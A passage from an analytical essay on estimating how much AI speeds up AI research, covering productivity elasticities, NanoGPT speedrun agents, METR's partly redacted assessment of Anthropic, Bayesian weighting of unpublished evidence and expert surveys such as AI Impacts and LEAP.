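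Demirer and colleagues' elasticity of 0.25 adds to this doubt. Kwa considers even 0.3 implausible, because coding would have to be more than a hundred times faster. Their elasticity is between stages of software production, while Kwa's is between parts of a researcher's job. But if Anthropic's work has bottlenecks as tight as those on GitHub, much of the extra code probably contributes little. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 therefore seems somewhat high on this evidence alone, although he assumes that AI helps only with code.

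Research also needs computing power, so Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt to convert researchers' productivity into the pace of progress. Under this formula, making researchers 2.8 times as productive speeds up progress about 1.8 times, and doubling the pace requires making them about 3.5 times as productive. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that AI had sped up its progress by well under a factor of two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports Greenblatt's lower estimate that AI had made Anthropic's staff 1.6 times as productive. Todd estimates that this would speed up progress about 1.2 times, while the formula Kwa uses would give 1.3.

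### The NanoGPT contest

Another approach is to measure research results directly. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to under 90 seconds. An AI agent shared credit with a person for four of them. None of the four introduced a deep new idea, but they looked similar to recent human records chosen at random. One agent noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, which people had missed for months.

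The public record doesn't show how much those agents cost or how often they failed. METR (2026) compared costs in its own agent runs, where progress soon levelled off. It used what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the human on any smaller budget and less on any larger one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no real improvements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 did, but no agent's horizon exceeded about $3,000, roughly the cost of 20 hours of a skilled researcher's time.

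The human figures in this comparison are rough, since METR based them mainly on interviews with two contributors and estimates by a language model. Its agents also ran experiments wastefully, though METR doubts that a better setup would change the horizon much. METR left a larger gap in the evidence by testing only agents working alone, since a person working with an agent might do much better than either would alone.

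Agents with far more computing power have done better on a version of the contest that limits which parts of the training method they can change. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that agents made about 10,000 training runs and reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline. In later results from Prime Intellect, the best agent, Claude Fable 5, needed 2,726 steps, but the human record had fallen to 2,600. If the rules were the same in both sets of results, agents improved quickly, but people, perhaps with AI's help, improved more.

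### Has the rate of discovery risen?

If AI were greatly speeding up research, discoveries should be arriving faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looks for such a speedup in public records from computer security, mathematics and algorithms, treating January 2026 as a possible turning point.

The clearest change is in security. Developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 security flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of the 39. Microsoft disclosed flaws at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate, but only 1.3 percent of those disclosures mentioned AI. The number of important flaws may not have risen as much as the total. Newly disclosed flaws rose 45 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, while flaws that attackers were known to have exploited rose only 10 percent. Exploitation can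 lag by months or years, so that gap may narrow.

Mathematics has probably sped up too, but the speedup is harder to measure. Monthly submissions of combinatorics papers to a public archive nearly doubled between January and July 2026, which could mean more results or just more papers. AI also helped solve three problems from well-known lists that mathematicians had drawn up in advance. These solutions are better evidence than the submission counts because nobody could choose the problems to suit AI, but there are only three of them.

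For algorithms, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven records, including those for NanoGPT and the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and none of the gains has been credited to AI. Algorithms are the most relevant of the three fields to takeoff because better algorithms would drive a software feedback loop.

The result is decent evidence against a large speed-up in public work on algorithms, but much weaker evidence about AI companies, which spend more on AI research and keep many improvements secret. Anthropic has also limited how much its public models help with developing frontier language models. Even if AI were making private research 1.7 times as fast, the public records might look the same. Some of these records are also too sparse to show a recent change. The text-compression record hasn't moved since 2023, and one of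 the other series has only one data point a year.

The differences between fields may also come from unequal spending. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing security flaws, and nobody has made a comparable public effort to speed up Stockfish. Giving agents the same budget in each field would help show how much of the difference comes from money and how much from how well AI suits the work.

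### Company measures and missing data

Anthropic publishes its own measure, the R&D Automation Index. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

Anthropic used its own models for these ratings. A model might overrate how much of the work another model led. If Anthropic changed the rating model between February and August, that could also explain some of the rise. The company could check the ratings by having people rate a random sample of the work without seeing the model's ratings.

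Even an accurate index wouldn't measure how much research has sped up. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would be about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup could be larger if Claude also helped with work that people led, or smaller if people spent a lot of time supervising and correcting Claude.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list data that companies could collect. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they want figures on researchers and computing power. They also recommend tracking the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than people, running randomized comparisons of people and AI, and recording how researchers divide their time. Companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which could publish industry totals.

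Time records would be particularly useful for testing Kwa's estimate, which depends on how much of their time Anthropic's researchers used to spend coding. Records of how they divide their time now would also show which row of his table is most accurate.

Chan and colleagues also want companies to track whether AI speeds up safety research as much as capabilities research. A company-wide average can't show this, and existing data provide little evidence about it. A company could start by asking safety and capabilities staff the same survey questions, though METR's first trial is a good reason to check their answers against measured work.

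## Claims that rest on unpublished or redacted evidence

The companies that do AI research have the best data on how much AI speeds it up, and outsiders mostly learn about these data from short public statements. Unpublished support is evidence that someone cites for a claim but that readers cannot inspect. Forecasters who ignore all of it lose some of the most relevant evidence, but if they accept all of it, a company can settle any dispute by saying that it has the data.

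### What readers can still check

Readers can check a forthcoming paper once it is published. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) listed as forthcoming a study of whether success on SWE-bench Verified translates into useful work. METR published that study, in which maintainers judged AI-written code, in March 2026. The same progress report described METR's second trial of programmers' productivity as already larger than the first, but the missing developers and tasks later made that trial hard to interpret. It would have been wrong to count the trial in advance as strong evidence.

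Some forecasts also cite unpublished work. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave dates for human-level AI from a survey that he and Vincent Müller had not yet published. The paper came out in 2016 with the same median year, 2040.

A personal communication, such as an AI researcher's remark to a forecaster, gives readers the name of someone who can confirm it, but no information about the data behind it. Repetition can also hide where the claim came from. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, stated that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 if warming continued at its current rate. It cited a report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken the date from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*. The magazine had interviewed one glaciologist, Syed Hasnain, who later called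 the date speculation. The IPCC retracted the claim in 2010, after other glaciologists pointed out that such thick ice could not melt that fast.

When a company publishes a figure without its method, outsiders can still compare it with other figures. Kwa (2026) estimated uplift from Anthropic's statement about merged code, but he had to assume that a line of code was worth as much as before, which Anthropic could have checked. Statements about a company's plans give outsiders even less evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it had delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. The blog's writer still believes that the schedule changed, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries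 legal risk.

Outside reviewers sometimes see data that they can't publish. Readers can't assess that data themselves, so they have to judge the reviewers' competence, independence and terms of access.

### How selective release weakens a finding

Suppose a company studies whether AI has doubled the pace of its research. It would publish a favourable finding with probability 0.9 if the pace has doubled and 0.3 if it hasn't, perhaps because it made an honest mistake or picked its best-looking measure. The publication has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3, so a reader who gave the claim a 20 percent chance should raise that to 43 percent.

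If the reader knows that the company did the study but published no favourable finding, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and a probability of 20 percent falls to about 3 percent. But readers rarely know which studies a company has done, so they usually can't make this correction.

Medical researchers have measured how large the effect can be. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared the US Food and Drug Administration's assessments of 74 registered antidepressant trials with the versions in medical journals. The agency considered 38 of the trials favourable, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36, journals published 11 in a way that made them look favourable, published 3 as unfavourable, and did not publish 22. A trial the agency considered favourable was therefore about 3.2 times as likely to produce a favourable article as one of the others (37/38 divided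 by 11/36), which is very close to the ratio in the example.

Companies can also choose which measures to report. Suppose a company tracks ten independent indicators, each of which is certain to show a real doubling and has a 5 percent chance of showing one that hasn't happened. The chance that at least one gives a false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. A doubling on a single indicator named in advance would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 20, but if the company reports whichever of the ten shows a doubling, the ratio is only about 2.5.

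Hidden evidence should also move a reader only so far. The chance of getting a report when the claim is true can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by the chance of getting the same report when the claim is false. If a reader thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that a reviewer would report a doubling that hadn't happened, the ratio is at most 10, even if the reviewer has seen conclusive data. A ratio of 10 raises a 20 percent probability to 71 percent, so the reader should go no higher than that.

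### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, makes the most important recent claim that rests on unpublished or redacted evidence. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Several people shared the work, which amounted to about two and a half full-time positions, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

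According to long extracts from the assessment on thezvi, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, historical data on the efficiency of its algorithms, and figures for training compute, headcount and spending on AI agents. METR also saw surveys of staff uplift, counts of merged code and internal documents about what AI had contributed to research on its own. It held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic refused to provide information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

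Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They had previously thought a large acceleration unlikely, because improvements get harder to find and progress depends on growth in computing power. Their earlier doubt makes the conclusion somewhat more convincing, since they weren't looking to confirm something they already believed.

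### Behind the 1.9-fold estimate

The main public evidence is Anthropic's capabilities index, the AECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate changed more when METR varied which models to include and the assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are.

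| Analysis | Acceleration | Months of progress, at the old pace, in the past year |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times | 23 |
| 95% interval for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 18 to 34 |
| Alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 13 to 35 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times | 17 |

Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well. METR says the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they account for part of the 1.9-fold increase.

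The trend also depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. METR dated models by when most of Anthropic's employees could first use them, which let it put unreleased and public models on one timeline. Mowshowitz says adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, a change an outsider with only public scores couldn't have found.

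METR says it may have underestimated the acceleration if some growth rates have risen again recently, or overestimated it because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow or because the index mostly covers tasks with checkable answers. Tech Trenches' writer, who uses coding agents daily, avoided Anthropic's newest model for most of the year because its predecessors followed instructions better. One customer's experience can't refute the index, but it's a reminder that the index doesn't measure everything people want from a model.

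### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. The size of AI's effect under that guess depends on how much progress has sped up. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI added about 0.7 times the old pace. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, AI added about 0.3 times the old pace.

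The public evidence that AI caused the acceleration is weaker than the public evidence that the acceleration happened. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that AI had led people to try far more ideas, each of which used to take a day or two to implement.

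The assessment includes results from informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's internal chat system, in which staff voted with emoji on how much AI helped them. On average, they said the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Under the formula Kwa used to convert uplift into pace, a 3.5-fold gain is enough to double the pace, so a true twelvefold gain should have much more than doubled it. Either staff overstated their gain by a factor of three or more, or research at Anthropic has much tighter bottlenecks than the formula assumes. METR says the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace, but answers this imprecise would also be consistent with many other figures.

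METR also saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. This finding matters most for takeoff speed, because models of a software feedback loop differ mainly in how they treat bottlenecks. It is also the hardest for readers to check, because Anthropic redacted the analysis. METR isn't confident in the finding, since its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

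### What Anthropic withheld

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept the right to state its broad conclusions, disclose that material had been redacted, and tell readers whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss. The withheld items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

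According to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal". Other experts might have read the same evidence differently, so this is worse than if Anthropic had withheld one decisive measurement.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. He also argued that publishing what was driving the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster, and so increase the risks that worried METR.

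That is a good reason to hide Anthropic's methods, but a weaker reason to hide totals. Rivals would learn little about how to improve algorithmic efficiency from its yearly growth rate, but economists could combine that rate with the growth rate of research effort to estimate the returns to research. Anthropic could argue that rivals would learn even from a total how much there is to find, but it has not publicly explained why each category needed protection.

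Critics disagreed about how to respond. Brinsa argues that if a model helps to build its successor, oversight has to happen between a private advance and its disclosure. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was worth having despite them, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full version. Legislators could then read the evidence without competitors seeing it, a distinction that Anthropic's reasoning does not make.

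METR's companion report allows a rare comparison between a public summary and the private version. According to Brinsa, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described a significant but less than twofold speed-up from AI. In the version METR read, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was probably too high, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated that one of the private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97.

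A reader told only that a figure was "less than 2" could easily have imagined something nearer 1.2 than 1.97, and the two would lead to very different forecasts. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

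### Who had something to gain

Anthropic shares began trading on 19 November, two weeks after METR's report, in an offering that Tech Trenches puts at $81 billion. Investors might welcome news that the company was improving its models twice as fast, but faster progress could also bring Anthropic's own safety rules into force and encourage governments to add more. Since Anthropic had reasons to want both a high figure and a low one, readers should trust its figures less without assuming that they are too high or too low.

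METR also has potential conflicts of interest. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

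Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety research. No finding was suppressed, but a company that can end part of a review can influence which findings exist. Because METR disclosed this, readers can take it into account.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic soon made a claim with even less public support. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of capability progress, compared with the pace without significant help from AI. On 10 November the company told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, notes that the company based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

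The policy allows this. Benchmark scores rise only after the research that produced the better model, so a company that waited for them would act too late. But the filing doesn't identify the future models or say how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR had seen forecasts for future models, but these were among the evidence Anthropic wouldn't let it describe. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether the filing relies on a careful forecast or a cautious guess.

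Zinner also compared successive versions of the prospectus. In October, Anthropic warned that it might identify a significant acceleration only afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. A company gains little from telling investors that it missed something important about its own research, so this admission deserves more weight than a favourable statement. If Anthropic would admit this with probability 0.5 if it were true and 0.05 if it were false, the likelihood ratio is 10.

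McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of the pace of progress in the coming weeks, including where it stood against its policy. Anthropic again promised more soon in its documentation for a new model on 9 November. On 12 November, Zinner could find no separate announcement of the threshold decision, and the latest dated entry on the company's policy page was the August risk report. Tech Trenches, writing after 30 November, cites METR's assessment as the strongest evidence for the acceleration, along with Anthropic's earlier automation index, and mentions no new analysis.

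### When the conclusion is right but the evidence is poor

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR agreed with that conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. Anthropic's wider argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. METR reported something close to this six months later.

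METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only had the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field. A forecaster can treat any claim that rests on unpublished evidence the same way, by estimating how probable it would be if the company had said nothing. If public evidence already makes the claim probable, then its turning out to be true is little reason to trust the company more.

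The miscounted response also shows that access to private evidence can expose errors. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the private material it drew on, including the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from monitoring for acceleration. Readers who saw only a one-sentence summary of the survey could not have noticed the mistake.

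### Rules in other fields

Before the glacier error, the IPCC already required authors to check the quality of unpublished sources, but the authors had not followed this rule properly. The IPCC tightened its rules in 2011 and no longer accepts blogs or personal communications of scientific results as sources. Authors may still use unpublished reports if they explain the reports' value and supply copies that reviewers can request.

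AI forecasters couldn't adopt the whole rule without excluding most of what anyone knows about acceleration inside companies. They could more easily adopt the requirement to supply copies. If a few experts independent of both Anthropic and METR could read the full report under a confidentiality agreement, those experts could say whether they drew the same conclusions, and competitors wouldn't see the report.

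Systematic reviewers of medical treatments take almost the opposite approach to the IPCC's. They look for unpublished trials, because companies are more likely to publish favourable ones, and consider how missing results could change the answer. Cochrane, which produces such reviews, also learned to be careful with summaries. In 2006 its reviewers accepted that the flu drug Tamiflu reduced complications, based on an analysis of ten company trials, eight of which had never been published in full. After a Japanese paediatrician questioned this in 2009, the reviewers spent years obtaining the full trial reports from the manufacturer, Roche. In 2014 they found no good evidence that the drug reduced hospital admissions or serious complications.

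METR helped to develop AEF-1, a standard for the independence, access and transparency of third-party AI evaluations. METR's November assessment does fairly well on independence and very well on access, but badly on transparency of evidence, as METR admits. Good access can't make up for this, because it informs the reviewer but doesn't help anyone else check the evidence.

The terms of such reviews are still changing. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. In October Anthropic described three tiers of access. Only evaluators in the lowest tier need its permission to publish, but it can require redactions from those in the higher two, who may criticise those redactions publicly. METR is in the top tier, and six of its employees have access similar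 to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. McCandlish says the November assessment began before this arrangement and was separate from it.

The need for permission brings back the problem of selective release. If a company can block an unwelcome report, readers see only the reports it allowed, even if the evaluator is honest. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes making testing, auditing and embedded evaluators part of US law. A law could stop companies from choosing what to release, but it would have to specify who sees the evidence as well as who collects it.

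### Grading unpublished claims

A forecaster can quantify these considerations by estimating how often each kind of support would appear if the claim were true and if it were false. The illustrative probabilities below are for the claim that AI has doubled a company's pace of progress, and they assume a reader who initially gives that claim a 20 percent chance of being true.

| Support for the claim | Chance if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
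|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company states it without a method | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| Reviewer sees the data but needs permission to publish | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 50% |
| Reviewer publishes its own conclusion, with the evidence redacted | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 67% |
| Company publishes data and method, and others reproduce the result | 0.8 | 0.02 | 40 | 91% |

Most of the difference between the rows comes from the estimated chance of a false report, so that estimate deserves the most scrutiny. Legal liability lowers the chance, as does a reviewer's record of publicly disagreeing with the company, which METR has. A conflict of interest raises it, as does vagueness, because a vague claim is compatible with more outcomes.

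The ratios in different rows shouldn't be multiplied when they rest on the same data. McCandlish's agreement with METR adds little to METR's report, since both had seen Anthropic's internal figures. Multiplying 3 by 8 would raise a reader's probability from 20 to 86 percent, but the evidence warrants something closer to 67 percent. Newspaper articles about the report add no evidence.

Different claims in one report can also deserve different grades. METR's finding that progress has sped up at all has some support from public models and the published index estimates, so it deserves a higher grade than the third row gives. The claim that the pace has doubled deserves about the third row's grade. The 80 percent attribution to AI deserves a lower one, because METR calls it a guess and Anthropic's staff disagree about it. The claim that there are no bottlenecks should move a forecast only slightly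 until someone can publish the analysis.

A promise of future evidence should count for less if the evidence doesn't arrive. Suppose a company has a 0.8 probability of publishing its promised analysis within a year if its claim is true, and a 0.4 probability if the claim is false. Failure to publish within a year then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2/0.6, or one third. This cancels the likelihood ratio of 3 from the company's original statement, so the reader should return to the original estimate of 20 percent.

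## Surveys of experts

Forecasters who can't see inside AI companies can ask AI researchers what they expect. Researchers know the technology well, and some have seen evidence which their employers won't publish. A survey records their opinions as numbers, but usually not the reasoning behind them.

### How the AI Impacts surveys work

AI Impacts has run the best-known series of expert surveys four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) describe the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They looked for the email address of everyone who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research, and found 18,459 that worked. They offered each person $50, because people offered that amount in a pilot had responded much more often. In total, 2,778 people (15 percent) replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the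 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which exists when machines can, without human help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider whether this is feasible, not whether anyone has adopted it, and to assume that no major disruption stops science.

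Half of the respondents gave the number of years until they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of this. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, then averaged the curves year by year. The published median is the year in which the average curve reaches 50 percent.

That median may not match anyone's opinion. If one person sees a 90 percent chance by 2040 and another sees 10 percent, the average is 50 percent, though neither of them would give even odds. Averaging the years directly would be worse. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that the mean answer for the number of years until a 50 percent chance of automating all occupations was 784,000, presumably because a few people wrote "never", which the researchers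 recorded as 100 million years.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) presents the first round of the survey, which went to authors from only two conferences. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the results of the latest round.

| Survey run in | Replies (response rate) | Median for every task | Median for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
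| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (about 17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 (10%) | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first reported 2059 as the 2022 survey's median forecast for when machines could do every task, then changed it to 2060 after improving its data cleaning. The latest analysis uses 1,580 of the 2,052 replies because the researchers excluded replies from people they had invited by mistake.

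AI Impacts published the latest round in September 2026, but the respondents answered in December 2024, before the release of any model with a two-hour time horizon. Citing the 2042 median as researchers' reaction to the models of 2026 would therefore be a mistake.

The change in forecasts between survey rounds is more reliable than any single forecast date, because AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical. It widened its invitations from two venues to six in 2023, but respondents from the original two venues gave answers very similar to those of the other respondents. A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) doesn't fit into the series, because it asked about 90 percent of tasks instead of all of them.

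Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' expected date for the final goal moved 13 years earlier, but their expected dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within ten years, so their dates had less room to move. Even so, the difference suggests that a general change of mood affected researchers' long-range answers.

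### Framing effects

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was 2116, compared with 2047 for every task. That gap is 69 years, and it was more than fifty years in all the other rounds too. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, and if anything earlier. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the gap can't come from asking different kinds of people.

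Asking for a year or for a probability also matters. For high-level machine intelligence, people who gave years put the 50 percent point 17 years away in 2023, and people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Adamczewski published the median answers before any curve-fitting:

| Question in 2023 | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
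| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (tasks) or 50 years (occupations) | 50% | 10% |

In the first column, one group gave a 50 percent chance within 20 years. The other group, which was asked differently, gave only a 30 percent chance within 20 years and didn't reach 50 percent until 40 years. Nobody knows which way of asking gives more accurate forecasts, so AI Impacts weights the two equally.

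Grace and colleagues can't explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and those for occupations, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents answered the question about occupations after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers, and after naming a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have taken "occupation" to include physical work or, despite the instruction not to, have thought about when employers would replace people.

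The survey told respondents to think about the feasibility of full automation of labour, not its adoption. Sarma and colleagues' review nonetheless describes full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. If professional reviewers can misread the definition, some respondents probably did too.

The date also depends on the choice of analysis. Adamczewski combined the two questions with equal weight and used the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The same 2023 answers then gave a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. He has little confidence that the median is better than the mean, but thinks one combined result would make it harder for people to pick the date they prefer. In a check of 20 articles citing the survey, six gave only the date for tasks, one gave both dates and 13 gave neither.

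### Whether respondents have settled beliefs

Someone with a settled view of when AI will do every task would give consistent answers however the question was framed. The large framing effects suggest that many respondents had no settled view and worked out an answer on the spot, using whatever the question brought to mind. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" rather than say that experts disagree.

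Experts' answers can reveal large changes in opinion even when their beliefs are unsettled and depend on how a question is worded. In 2023, even the group that gave later dates put high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, which was closer than the 37 years in the combined 2022 results. The shift in opinion was therefore large enough to show up despite the framing effect. A difference of five or ten years between two surveys with different wording is too small to distinguish from that effect.

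### Views on takeoff speed

AI Impacts also asks what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrives. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster within two years, and an 80 percent chance that it would be within thirty. The median chances that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions were 10 percent within two years and 60 percent within thirty. The median respondent also rated the argument that AI doing nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years as about as likely as not to be broadly correct.

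These forecasts are much slower than those of the AI Futures Project. Eli Lifland gave a 30 percent chance of superintelligence within one year of an automated coder, a less capable starting point than a machine that can do everything.

Answers about takeoff hardly changed between 2016 and 2023, while the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 14 years earlier. Recent progress evidently led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner without changing their views on what would follow. That makes some sense, because a better chatbot is only weak evidence about the returns to AI research. But only about 300 people answered each takeoff question in 2023, and they had no more direct evidence about a feedback loop than the modellers did.

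### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025 and plans to survey the panel monthly for three years. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the public. More than half of the experts are economists or work on AI policy, so the panel includes people with knowledge that many AI researchers lack.

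When a survey returns to the same people, a change in the results can't come simply from a change in who answered. Between the summer of 2025 and spring 2026, the experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is an impact comparable to that of electricity. The superforecasters' average rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

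The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports survey answers about AGI from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost at most five times as much to run as human labour. An AI that could do all AI research but only mediocre legal work wouldn't qualify.

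The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, who also gave 80 percent, expects it in 2047. People often leave out this condition when they quote the dates. Multiplying by 80 percent gives a rough idea of the experts' overall forecast:

| By | Chance if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance |
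|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |

The overall chance reaches 50 percent in about 2058, eight years after the date most readers will remember. This estimate is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.

The strict definition explains only part of the gap between LEAP and forecasters who expect an automated coder in 2027. AI that took over AI research in 2027 and then improved quickly should meet LEAP's definition long before 2050, so someone who accepts both dates has to expect slow progress in between. The experts seem to expect a long delay between success on tests and AGI, since their median date for AI that completes eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time is 2030.

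The wording also asks people to predict the panel's opinion. An expert who expects AGI in 2040, followed by five years of argument about whether it really is AGI, should answer 2045. The Forecasting Research Institute once misreported answers to a similar question. It asked what share of panelists would choose each of three scenarios as the best description of AI in 2030, then presented the average share for one scenario, 23 percent, as that scenario's probability. But an expert who is certain that 23 out of 100 panelists will choose a scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a 23 percent chance that all of them will. The institute corrected its wording after titotal and others raised the problem, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

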